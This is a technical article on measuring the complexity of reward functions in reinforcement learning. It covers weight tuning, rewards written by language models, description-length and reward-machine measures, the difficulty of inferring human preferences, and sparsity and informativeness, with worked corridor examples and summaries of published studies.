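The method can also favour guidance over outcomes. Suppose measuring collisions adds 10 to the total instead of 3. The selection with the lowest total is then speed, following distance and hard braking, all of which describe how to drive. This selection covers collisions through their causes, which assumes that those causes determine whether a collision happens, but another driver can hit a car that is moving slowly and keeping its distance. A weighted sum of speed and following distance also cannot express that high speed is more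 dangerous when the gap is short.

Once the terms are fixed, Shi and Knox find the weights by asking the designer to choose between pairs of invented outcomes. Each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a plane through the origin. They pick each question so that this plane passes near the centre of the remaining weights, so either answer rules out a large share of them. The number of questions is O(n log κ), where κ = nR/ε, n is the number of terms, R is the size of the initial region of weights and ε is the acceptable error. Halving ε therefore adds a number of questions roughly proportional to n.

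If the terms are collisions and hard braking, the only free weight is the number of episodes of hard braking that are as bad as one collision. If that number lies between 0 and 1,000, the first question would compare one collision with 500 episodes of hard braking, and ten questions would narrow the number down to a range of about 1. Shi and Knox take the bound on the number of questions from earlier work on convex optimisation and do not test the method on people. The method skips any question that earlier answers have settled, so the answers cannot contradict each other. For the same reason, one mistaken answer can permanently rule out the right weights.

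### How much the weights matter

Most designers find their weights by trial and error. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues warn that this can overfit the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training, so that comparisons between algorithms favour the one used for tuning.

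Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Their computational experiments showed that reward functions can be overfit to particular algorithms and their settings, and they saw signs of this when they observed experts designing rewards. The experts also tended to judge each action in isolation, although agents maximise the sum of rewards over a whole run.

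Other experiments make tuning look much easier. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), Selder, Kristensson and colleagues trained over 500 policies to control a simulated human arm, usually with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. The reward had three terms: a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty for the distance between finger and button, and a penalty for effort.

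Without the effort term, and with a distance weight of 1, every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100 gave a success rate of 100%. Training took longer with larger bonuses, rising from 12 million steps at a weight of 8 to 24 million at 100. With the bonus weight fixed at 8, distance weights from 0.1 to 10 also made hardly any difference. This second test adds less evidence than it seems to, because with two terms only the ratio of their weights matters, and its ratios of bonus to distance, from 0.8 to 80, were within the range the first test had covered.

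The choice of terms mattered more than their weights. With only the bonus or only the distance term, success rates were below 25%. The same two terms also worked for typing on a keyboard, with a bonus weight of 30.

The results were more sensitive to the effort weight. For three of the four effort formulas, weights above 10 stopped the arm from doing the task or left it pressing only the nearest button. The team's earlier study of 60 policies, *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025), had already found this weight to be critical. The bonus weight mattered more when the task was to follow a moving target, where the agent received the bonus at every time step its finger was inside the target. Weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well, but a weight of 8 made the arm less accurate.

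*Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (Turcato, Iovino and colleagues, 2025) gives an even simpler example of a sensitive weight. An agent moves a point on a plane towards a target, and its reward at each step is a constant bonus minus the point's distance from the target. The agent learned well with a bonus of 1 and much worse with a bonus of 10. If all runs have the same length, the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's return, so both rewards rank policies the same way. The larger bonus then only makes learning harder, because differences in distance become small compared with the total reward.

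These results differ partly because some terms are added more often than others. The button bonus comes once per trial, while the bonuses for tracking and for moving the point come at every step, so the same weight adds up to much more for them. Selder and colleagues suspect that this is why smaller bonuses work better for tracking.

Counting terms also doesn't show whether they conflict. Moving a finger towards a button and pressing it are compatible goals, so almost any positive weights lead to the same behaviour. Saving effort conflicts with moving at all, and driving fast conflicts with avoiding collisions, so the weights determine what the agent does. A reward function with ten compatible terms may therefore be easier to tune than one with two conflicting terms.

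Selder and colleagues varied the weights within a fixed training setup and mainly measured success, whereas Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward that suits one algorithm also suits others. If a wide range of weights works under one algorithm, overfitting is less of a worry but still possible.

### Rewards that language models write

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. A model writes a reward function as code, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on 21 simulated control tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mostly changed the weights, not the structure.

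Rewards written by a language model can look much like hand-written ones. For a robot that had to press a button, the terms included reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred. In one round of this task, a method called Eureka had the model write eight candidate rewards. The agents trained on these rewards had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

Some methods handle terms and weights separately. Language to Rewards has the model set only the weights of terms that engineers have defined in advance. R* copies terms from one reward into another, then refits the numbers to comparisons between stretches of behaviour. Many methods also tell the model how the value of each term changed during training, which ought to help it decide what to adjust. But in a test of 30 design choices, only four clearly improved results, and feedback on individual terms was not among them.

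Turcato and colleagues avoid repeated tuning by fixing the most important weight with a formula. GPT-4 writes the guidance terms and a test for success, and the agent receives a final reward when it passes the test:

final reward = 10 × T × max(sum of the positive terms at that step, 1)

Here T is the maximum number of steps in a run. If T is 100 and the positive terms add up to 2 at the end, the final reward is 2,000. The agent can have collected at most 200 before that, if the positive terms are never larger than at the end. The reward for finishing the task is therefore always at least ten times what the agent could collect along the way.

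Rubric rewards use a similar weighted sum to train language models. A grader, often another language model, checks an answer against a list of criteria and adds up the points. For a medical question, a rubric might give 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about current medication and −4 for stating a wrong dose. An answer that advises urgent care, doesn't ask about medication and states a wrong dose scores 1 out of a possible 8.

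This rubric has three terms, two free weights and three conditions. As with Shaped, the count depends on the wording, since one could split "advises urgent care" into recognising the emergency and saying where to go. If each question has its own rubric, the reward for the whole training set contains all their criteria, and one has to decide whether to count repeated criteria more than once. The count also leaves out the grader. "Explains the risks clearly" is a single criterion, but what counts as clear depends on the billions of parameters in the model that applies it.

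## Measuring description length

Rewriting a formula can change its number of terms without changing the reward. We could instead consider every way of writing the reward and measure only the shortest. Kolmogorov complexity does this with computer programs:

K(R) = the length in bits of the shortest program that computes R

All four ways of writing Shaped then have the same value, because they compute the same function. But the value depends on the programming language, and no algorithm can compute it for every reward.

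### Why the language matters

The invariance theorem limits how much the language matters. Take two general-purpose languages, A and B. Someone can write an interpreter for B in A, and putting this interpreter in front of any B program turns it into an A program. Therefore

K_A(R) ≤ K_B(R) + c

where c is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every R. Swapping the languages gives a bound in the other direction. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes the general result: a universal language compresses at least as well as any other description method, up to a constant that does not depend on the object.

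The constant is negligible for a video file, but for a short reward function it can be larger than the program itself. Suppose each interpreter takes 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits, and the shortest programs for two rewards in language A have 200 and 300 bits. Under the theorem, either reward could then have the shorter program in language B. The constant can also be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that one can design a language in which the program for any chosen object is just "0".

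Even in a single language, no program can compute K for every reward. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all possible reward tables in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. The second program would add only a few lines to the first, so it would probably be much shorter than a million bits. If it weren't, we could raise the threshold enough by adding a few digits. It would then print a table that no program of its length can print, which is a contradiction. Any program that prints a given table gives an upper bound on K for that table, but there is no general way to confirm that the program is the shortest.

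The minimum description length principle avoids this problem by fixing a code in advance. It then chooses the model that minimises

total length = length of the model + length of the data, given the model

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) calls description length a practical approximation of Kolmogorov complexity. Almost any code can be used, as long as its lengths ℓ satisfy Kraft's inequality, which requires the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all models to be at most 1. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) notes that at most 2ᵏ models can then have a length of k bits or less. Few rewards can therefore have short descriptions, and the choice of code determines which ones do.

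### The corridor in two languages

If rewards in the corridor are multiples of 0.1 from −2 to 2, there are 41 possible values. The first language describes a reward function as a table with ten rows. Each entry takes log₂ 41 ≈ 5.4 bits, so every reward function takes about 54 bits and all are equally complex in this language.

Other table codes describe some rewards in fewer bits than others. If a code covers only rewards that are 1 in one row and 0 in the others, describing Sparse means identifying one of ten rows, which takes log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. Another code lists each distinct value once, then points to one of them for each row. Shaped has nine distinct values in its ten rows, so this code takes 48 bits to list the values and 3.2 bits per row to point to them, or 32 bits for all ten rows. The total is 80 bits, which is longer than the plain list.

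The second language uses formulas written with 32 symbols, so each symbol takes five bits. A comparison counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The formula "s < s′ = 4" means that s is less than s′ and s′ is 4. The table gives all lengths in bits.

| Reward | Naming the rows that pay 1 | Listing the values, then pointing to them | Plain list | Formula | Length of formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 3.3 | 21 | 54 | s < s′ = 4 | 25 |
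| Left-end | 3.3 | 21 | 54 | s = s′ = 0 | 25 |
| Progress-only | 7.7 | 21 | 54 | s < s′ | 15 |
| Shaped | not possible | 80 | 54 | (s < s′ = 4) + γs′ − s | 60 |

(The 7.7 bits for Progress-only assume that the code covers rewards with exactly four paying rows.)

Progress-only is more complex than Sparse when we describe the rewards by naming rows, but simpler when we write formulas. Both languages are reasonable. The invariance theorem doesn't apply to either, because it covers only languages that can express any computation.

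The gap between Sparse and Shaped also depends on the language. With 1,000 states, a table for Shaped has 2,000 rows, while identifying the one row that Sparse rewards takes 11 bits. But the formula for Shaped is still only seven symbols longer than the one for Sparse, because the only change in each is that "4" becomes "999".

A code for equivalence classes could describe each class by its shortest formula. In the class that contains Sparse and Shaped, the formula "s = 4" takes 15 bits, fewer than either of them. Up to scale, this formula gives the reward that minimised the sparsity cost.

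When a log is small, its shortest description can use the wrong reward. Suppose an observer has a log of 32 steps and their rewards, and is choosing between Sparse, which is the true reward, and Progress-only. Progress-only is 10 bits shorter, but it wrongly predicts a reward for each step right that ends before state 4. Correcting one of these errors takes 5 bits, because the observer has to specify which of the 32 steps it occurred on. With one error in the log, Progress-only has the lower total. With two errors the totals are equal, and with three Sparse has the lower total.

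### Program length and running time

The simplest substitute for Kolmogorov complexity is the length of a program that computes the reward in a fixed language. For a fair comparison, the programs must also have access to the same library of functions, and comments and long variable names should not add to the length. The result is an upper bound, so a reward may look complex only because its program is longer than necessary.

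Program length leaves out running time. "Pay 1 if White can force a win from this position" takes a short program that searches every possible continuation, but no computer could finish the search from the opening position. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss two measures that include time. One adds the running time t to the length of the program, and the other adds only its logarithm:

length + log t

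With logarithms to base 2, this measure adds about 30 bits for a program that takes a billion steps, and one more bit each time the running time doubles. It is computable in principle, because once we have one working program, we need to check only a finite number of alternatives, each for a limited time. It does not include the work of finding a good policy.

### Reward machines

A reward machine describes a reward as a kind of flowchart. In the definition by Toro Icarte and colleagues, it has:

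- a set of events, such as "coffee" and "office";
- a finite set of machine states, including a starting state and possibly some terminal states;
- a rule that gives the next machine state, based on the current one and the events that just occurred;
- a rule that gives the reward.

A separate labelling function maps each transition (s, a, s′) to the events that occurred in it. In the simple version, each arrow in the flowchart has a fixed number as its reward. In the general version, each machine state has its own reward function R(s, a, s′).

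Here is a simple reward machine for the earlier task of bringing coffee to an office. The number after each event is the reward.

```
         other: 0                other: 0
           ┌──┐                    ┌──┐
           │  ▼                    │  ▼
start ──▶ [ u0 ] ── coffee: 0 ──▶ [ u1 ] ── office: 1 ──▶ end
```

This machine has two states, not counting the end state. No smaller machine works, because one state cannot record whether the agent has the coffee. This measure is easy to compute once we have a machine for the reward, because we can find the smallest one by merging states that never lead to different rewards.

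The number of states measures how much information about the past the reward function needs, and little else. Any reward that depends only on single transitions needs only one state, so all four corridor rewards have the same number of states as an arbitrary list of a million rewards. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' examples, the run ends without reward if the agent breaks a decoration on the way. This rule adds arrows and conditions to the machine, but the only state it adds is the end state.

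The measure can also overstate complexity. Collecting ten items in a fixed order and then delivering them takes 11 states. If the agent may collect them in any order, the machine needs a state for each possible set of collected items, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Yet the second task is at least as easy to describe in English as the first.

Recent research mostly treats the number of states as a practical limit on learning reward machines from experience. *FORM* (2025) counts the arrows that a learning algorithm has to consider. With n states, two of them terminal, there are (n − 2)(n − 1) possible arrows if each pair of states can have only one in each direction. That is 72 for 10 states and 342 for 20, and each arrow also needs a condition. *FORM* therefore uses first-order logic, in which a condition can refer to all objects of a kind instead of having a separate symbol for each. A richer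 language makes the machine smaller, as formulas did for Shaped.

Noise, by contrast, tends to increase the measured description length. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) considers algorithms that look for the smallest machine consistent with the observed rewards. If the rewards are noisy, this machine tends to become impractically large because it has to reproduce the noise. A baseline method in the paper first averages the rewards over many repetitions of the same sequence of events, but this works only if the agent can repeat sequences on demand.

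*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) learns machines from noisy records of events and also deals with missing examples, another source of error. An agent that always reaches the goal by the same path provides no examples of dead ends or other paths, so the algorithm adds examples generated from the machine it has learned so far. In both papers, the size of a learned machine depends on the quality of the data as well as the complexity of the reward.

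### Measuring how much data a learner needs

Many reward functions are now neural networks trained on human judgements. The obvious way to describe such a network is to list its parameters, and the length of the list is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter. A reward model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters takes 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. But this length is the same for every reward function the network can represent, including one that is zero everywhere.

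Online coding, also called prequential coding, measures the cost of learning a function instead of the cost of storing it. Imagine that Alice and Bob have the same list of transitions and identical copies of an untrained learner, but only Alice knows the rewards. For each transition, the learner gives a probability to every possible reward. Alice uses these probabilities to encode the true reward, which takes −log₂ p bits if the learner gave it probability p. Both then train their copies on the answer and go on to the next transition. At the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any parameters. The total cost is

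−log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ pₙ

where pᵢ is the probability that the learner gave to the i-th reward after training on the earlier ones. A function that the learner picks up quickly has a short code.

If the rewards are noisy, this total keeps growing as Alice sends more of them. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, avoid this by choosing a loss ε that counts as good enough. (The loss is the average cost of encoding a new example.) They propose two measures:

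- surplus description length: the sum, over all training set sizes, of the amount by which the loss exceeds ε;
- ε sample complexity: the number of examples the learner needs to bring the loss down to ε.

These measures were designed to compare ways of representing data, and were tested on handwritten digits. With 60 examples, the ordinary online code ranked features from a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress images, above both raw pixels and features from a network trained on photographs. With about 32,000 examples, the features from photographs were clearly the best, and their surplus description length at ε = 0.1 was about a seventh of that for raw pixels. With 60 examples, both new measures could give only lower bounds, which is better than giving a ranking that more data will reverse.

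We can apply the online code to the corridor by sending each of the ten rows once. The first learner ignores the states and actions and just counts how often it has seen each reward. After i rows, it gives each value the probability

(number of times it has seen the value + 1) / (i + 41)

The second learner assumes the reward is a weighted sum of s, s′ and an indicator for reaching the goal. If the earlier rows determine a reward, the learner predicts that value with certainty. Otherwise it assigns equal probability to all 41 values.

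| Reward | Cost with the counting learner | Cost with the weighted-sum learner |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 37 bits | 16 bits |
| Shaped | 54 bits | 16 bits |

The counting learner needs fewer bits for Sparse because each zero raises the probability it assigns to the next one. For the weighted-sum learner, both rewards have three unknown weights, and each takes 5.4 bits to learn. Neither result depends on the order of the rows. As Whitney and colleagues acknowledge, online coding thus replaces the choice of language with the choice of learner. This can be an advantage because people often know which learner they plan to use but not which programming language is right.

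*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) recommends online codes for a similar reason. A model can have a short description in one code and a very long one in another, and online coding avoids having to design a code for models.

Three other papers from 2026 develop the idea further. They concern supervised learning in general, but a reward model is also a predictor, so the same measures apply to it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract what it would cost to encode the same number of new examples with the final model:

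excess description length = online code length − n × loss of the final model on new examples

Excess description length needs only quantities that people can measure during and after training, unlike the version of surplus description length that uses the lowest possible loss. Random labels have high Kolmogorov complexity, but their excess description length is close to zero because nothing the model learns from them helps with new examples. A reward function that assigned a random reward to every situation would therefore count as simple by this measure if no situation came up twice.

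Yang, Shi and colleagues instead subtract the code length of the training examples under the final model, so they need no new examples. They prove that the expected difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters if the network fits its training data almost perfectly. On two image datasets, the difference correlated above 0.9 with the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

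The best evidence that such measures predict what a network learns comes from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. The digit's colour and a small watermark also helped predict the answer. The researchers measured how much information it took to learn each feature alone, and how well that feature then predicted the labels. From this they calculated how much training data would make a network switch from one feature to another. The predicted and observed amounts had a correlation of 0.976. This result doesn't show whether similar calculations work for the goals of trained agents, which learn from reward rather than from labels.

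### The length of the concepts

"Pay 1 if the customer is satisfied" is a short reward function only if the language already contains a definition of "satisfied". We can separate the two parts:

K(R) ≤ K(concepts) + K(R, given the concepts) + a constant

In this example, the last part of the reward takes a few symbols to write, and almost all the complexity is in the concept. Reward machines have the same division. The reward machine for the coffee task has two states, but for a robot with a camera, the labelling function has to recognise coffee and offices in images.

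*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) learns the reward machine and its labelling function together. It expresses the task as a list of logical conditions and uses a SAT solver to search for true-or-false values that satisfy them. Some of the conditions come from pairs of trajectories that must lead to different machine states. The labelling function is a table that records which events are true in each state of the environment. With 1,000 environment states and five events, the table has 5,000 entries, so writing it out without compression takes far more space than writing out a two-state machine.

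Whether to include the definitions of concepts in the description length depends on which rewards we are comparing. If two rewards both use "satisfied", its definition adds the same length to each, so we can ignore it. But suppose one reward counts satisfied customers and the other counts parcels that nobody returns. The two rewards are about equally long in a language that treats both concepts as basic. If we have to define the concepts, the second is probably much shorter, because a program can count returned parcels in a database.

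The description length of a reward function also depends on the concepts the learner already has, so it can be short for one learner and long for another even if they learn it from identical data. A pretrained model may already have a usable concept of satisfaction, and would then need few examples to learn the reward. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining lowers the description length of complex features in this way. Donoway and colleagues draw a related distinction between eliciting an ability that a model already has and teaching it a new one.

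### Inferring what a person wants

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't find people's reward functions by looking for the shortest explanation of their behaviour, even if those functions are simple. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. They assume that an observer knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every state, and looks for pairs of planner and reward function that produce it.

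Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy anyway. One might expect a preference for short descriptions to rule out strange pairs like this. But three of the strange pairs are very short. Suppose that someone in the corridor always walks right. The natural explanation is that they want to reach state 4 and plan well, but these pairs also fit:

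| Planner | Reward function | What this means in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere | The person wants nothing and walks right anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the policy takes, 0 otherwise | The person wants to walk right for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the policy takes, 0 otherwise | The person hates walking right and always does what they hate most |

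The proof starts with the shortest program that produces any planner-reward pair fitting the policy. Applying that planner to that reward gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. Each of the three therefore takes at most c more bits to describe than the shortest pair, where c is the length of the extra code.

A similar argument applies to the true reward R. If we replace R with −R and use a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before planning, the two changes cancel out. The behaviour is the same, and the description is only slightly longer. For example, someone who plans well and wants to reach state 4 behaves exactly like someone who wants to avoid it and plans as badly as possible. An AI system that chose the wrong explanation would work against what the person wants.

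These results require a language in which the extra steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if the steps take at most c bits, and leave the choice of how small c should be to intuition. Some assumption like this is necessary, since a specially designed language could make the true pair by far the shortest. Their assumption is weak because the steps are operations like changing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, which take a line or two in ordinary languages.

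Two explanations of nearly equal length can still differ in probability. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, a reversal that adds 5 bits makes −R 32 times less likely than R. Observing more behaviour doesn't change this ratio, because both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. The ratio also depends on the description language, since −R could be shorter than R in a language that describes goals as quantities to minimise.

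### Is the true explanation longer?

The theorem shows that the strange pairs are close to the shortest length, but not that they are shorter than the true pair. For that, Armstrong and Mindermann offer a conjecture and three informal arguments:

- The true pair contains a lot of detail about human biases. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
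- Judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so choosing one set of judgements takes extra information.
- People have looked for a simple method of separating wants from mistakes for a very long time and have not found one.

A critic can accept all three points and still reject the conjecture. The points suggest that the true pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest way to describe what a person does may be to describe what they want and how they plan. If so, because the strange pairs all contain the policy, their shortest programs would contain the true pair plus a few extra lines, and the true pair would be the shortest.

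The reply is that the true pair also determines how large a mistake each action is, while the strange pairs give trivial answers, such as that the person never makes mistakes. A program for the true pair therefore has to contain more information, unless there is a simple way to work out the mistakes from the behaviour. But the two sides disagree about whether such a way exists, and the failure to find one so far is only weak evidence against it.

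Another objection is that the argument would also undermine physics. We can explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions, or with only a single "law" that lists everything that happens. Physicists still prefer simple theories, and this has worked well. But a physicist can test a theory by its predictions, whereas all the pairs of planner and reward make the same predictions about the person. Someone who wants to help that person also has to know which part to satisfy and which to correct.

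The sign reversal is the strongest part of the argument because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the true pair is the shortest, its opposite is only a few bits longer.

Changing the measure of complexity doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the zero-reward pair stays close to minimum complexity when the measure includes running time, and that the other two do as well if the planner can read the reward's source code. Limiting only the length of the reward favours the zero-reward pair, since no reward is simpler than zero everywhere. Limiting only the length of the planner favours the other two. Requiring the planner and reward to have similar lengths would exclude all three, but a pair that behaves like the zero-reward pair in some states and like the second pair in the rest could still meet the requirement.

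Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. *preferences as an instinctive stance* develops this view by comparison with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats something as a rational agent to predict it. By contrast, we attribute preferences to find out what to satisfy, so the most compact prediction need not be the right answer.

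Examining the algorithm a person uses to make decisions might also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. If we could read her algorithm, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would first have to know which of its variables stand for cards and which for behaviour, and we can't tell that from the code alone.

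## Measuring sparsity

Sparse has a short description partly because nine of its ten entries are zero. Measures of sparsity look only at this feature. Engineers usually call a reward sparse when the agent receives nothing until it finishes the task, and dense when it receives something at most steps. There are at least three ways to put a number on this:

- non-zero share: the probability that a transition has a non-zero reward;
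- average absolute reward: the mean of |R(s, a, s′)|;
- time to first reward: the expected number of steps before the agent receives a non-zero reward.

All three depend on how often each transition occurs. One can weight all transitions equally or use the frequencies that some policy produces, and the choice matters a great deal, even in the corridor.

| Measure | Sparse | Left-end | Progress-only | Shaped |
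|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero share, ten rows weighted equally | 10% | 10% | 40% | 90% |
| Non-zero share, four steps right from state 0 | 25% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Non-zero share, always pressing left in state 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average absolute reward, ten rows weighted equally | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.81 |
| Expected steps to first reward, random actions | 20 | infinite | 2 | 2 |

Left-end can be the sparsest of the four or the densest, depending on the policy. Shaped is non-zero in 90% of the rows, but an agent that keeps pressing left in state 0 never receives a non-zero reward from it. A density figure therefore means very little unless it is reported with the distribution used to compute it.

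The expected time to first reward can be infinite even when most random runs receive a reward. Under Left-end, half of all random runs receive one on the first step, but one in five reaches state 4 first and can never receive one. Under Sparse, a random agent takes an average of 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps to reach each new state in turn, so the expected time to first reward is 20 steps. With n states it is n(n − 1), or 999,000 steps for 1,000 states. Lengthening the corridor from 5 to 1,000 states makes the non-zero share 200 times smaller and the expected time about 50,000 times longer.

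### Adding a constant

Adding a constant can make a sparse reward dense. If we add 0.01 to every entry of Sparse, all ten rows become non-zero. Every policy's return rises by 0.1, so the ordering stays the same, as with the constant in the highway reward. (This is potential shaping with Φ = −0.1 in every state.) The average absolute reward rises only from 0.1 to 0.11, but a larger constant would change it more.

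We could count the rows that differ from the most common value instead of those that differ from zero. This handles a constant added to every reward, but not other kinds of shaping. For those, we would have to search for the sparsest equivalent reward.

Adding the constant is harmless only because the task never ends. Suppose instead that a run stops when the agent reaches the goal, state 4, and we add c to the reward for every step. Walking straight to the goal then earns 0.729 + 3.439c, while never arriving earns 10c. If c is larger than 0.111, the agent does better by staying away.

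### Sparsity and informativeness

People often want sparse rewards because they are easier to read and debug. But an agent usually learns faster from a dense one. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021), in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treat this trade-off as an optimisation problem. A designer who already knows the optimal policies looks for a new reward function R that maximises informativeness, I(R), under three constraints:

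- R is non-zero only in the goal states and in at most B other states;
- no reward is larger in size than a fixed limit;
- any policy that is optimal for R is also optimal for the original reward.

One way to measure sparsity is to count the states in which at least one action has a non-zero reward, rather than counting state-action pairs. By this count, the Sparse and Left-end reward functions each have one rewarded state, Progress-only has four and Shaped has all five.

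Informativeness depends on how soon a mistake shows up in the rewards. Let δ*(s, a) be the return that an agent loses under the original reward if it takes action a once in state s and then acts optimally. Let δₕ(s, a) be the loss under the new reward when we count rewards only up to h steps ahead, so that h = 0 includes just the next reward. Then

I(R) = −Σ max(0, δ*(s, a) − δₕ(s, a))

where the sum covers all states, all non-optimal actions and a chosen set of horizons h. The highest possible value is zero. A reward reaches it if every mistake costs at least as much within each horizon as it really costs in the long run.

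In the corridor with Sparse as the original reward, moving left in states 0 to 3 loses 0.073, 0.154, 0.171 and 0.19. With h = 0, Sparse shows a loss only in state 3, so its informativeness is −(0.073 + 0.154 + 0.171) = −0.398. Shaped shows a loss of at least 0.9 in all four states, so its informativeness is 0.

Devidze and colleagues guarantee that every policy optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the original. They do this by requiring that, in each state, the target policy's action beat every non-optimal action by at least the smallest loss that such an action causes under the original reward. This guarantee is weaker than potential shaping's, because some of the original optimal policies may stop being optimal. The extra freedom allows the reward to be zero in most states.

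Once the rewarded states are fixed, standard methods can find the best rewards efficiently. The algorithm chooses the states one at a time, always adding the one that increases informativeness the most.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, compares eight rewards on a 7 by 7 grid divided into four rooms. The agent has to reach a goal in one corner, and one action in ten goes wrong. The informativeness values are averages over states and horizons.

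| Reward | Rewarded states | Informativeness | Episodes to reach 95% of the expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −0.156 | 20,570 |
| Optimised, 3 extra states | 4 | −0.084 | 1,514 |
| Optimised, 5 extra states | 6 | −0.071 | 822 |
| Optimised, 5 extra states chosen by hand | 6 | −0.107 | 14,252 |
| Hand-written, same 5 extra states | 6 | −0.112 | never |
| Optimised, no limit on states | 49 | 0 | 90 |
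| Shaped with the optimal return of the hand-written reward | 49 | −0.080 | 146 |
| Shaped with the original optimal return | 49 | 0 | 15 |

Three of these rewards have six rewarded states each. The agent needed 822 episodes to succeed with one and 14,252 with another, and it never succeeded with the third. The hand-written reward gave 1 for an optimal action and −1 for any other action in five states, mostly doorways. Its optimal policy was not optimal for the original task, even though the reward looks sensible.

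Informativeness predicts learning time much better than the number of rewarded states does, though not perfectly. Learning took 146 episodes with the reward that had an informativeness of −0.080, but 822 with the one at −0.071. Two other rewards both had the highest possible informativeness, yet learning took 15 episodes with one and 90 with the other.

In a second task, the agent had to pick up a key before going to the goal. It failed to learn from the original reward but learned from an optimised one that rewarded only five extra groups of states. The method's main limitation is that the designer needs to know an optimal policy, or a good approximation, before the agent starts learning. That requirement is reasonable for teaching people or for training many agents on a task that someone has already solved, but less so for a new task.

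Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, make the criterion depend on what the learner currently does. In the simplest version, informativeness is the average, over the learner's own states and actions, of

w(s) × π(a | s) × [A(s, a) − Ā(s)] × [R(s, a) − R̄(s)]

Here w(s) is how often the target policy visits state s, and π(a | s) is the probability that the learner takes action a in that state. A(s, a) is how good the action is under the original reward if the agent then follows the target policy. Ā(s) and R̄(s) are averages over the learner's actions in state s. The value is high when the reward favours actions that are better than the learner's usual ones.

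The designer then updates the reward during training. On versions of the same two tasks, agents learned faster from these changing rewards than from fixed ones, and the advantage was clearest when the agents started with different poor policies. Devidze and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, the number of updates the learner needs grows with the number of actions but not with the number of states.

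One weakness of the criterion is that a state where the learner almost always takes the same action adds almost nothing to the total, even if the action is wrong. This happens because both brackets in the formula are close to zero for that action. Still, unlike a count of zeros, the criterion can show that a reward is informative for one learner and useless for another.

### Equally dense rewards with opposite effects

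In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) kept a task fixed and varied what it rewarded. They trained six neural network architectures, five with a memory that carries information from step to step and one without. They trained each architecture with no exploration bonus, with E3B, and with NovelD. Both bonuses add reward for observations that are new within the current run, E3B at every step and NovelD only on first visits. They ran every combination with ten random seeds.

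Their main task, MysteryPath, has an invisible path from a starting point to a visible goal. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start, and the path stays the same until the run ends after at most 128 steps. The agent therefore has to find the path by trial and error and remember it. There were four rewards:

- sparse: 1 for reaching the goal;
- aligned: 0.1 for each step of progress along the path;
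- distractor: 1 for reaching the goal, plus about 0.0008 for each return to a known tile;
- penalty: 1 for reaching the goal, minus about 0.008 for each step off the path.

The table gives success rates late in training, first without a bonus and then with E3B.

| Architecture | Sparse | Aligned | Distractor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.03 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.17 |
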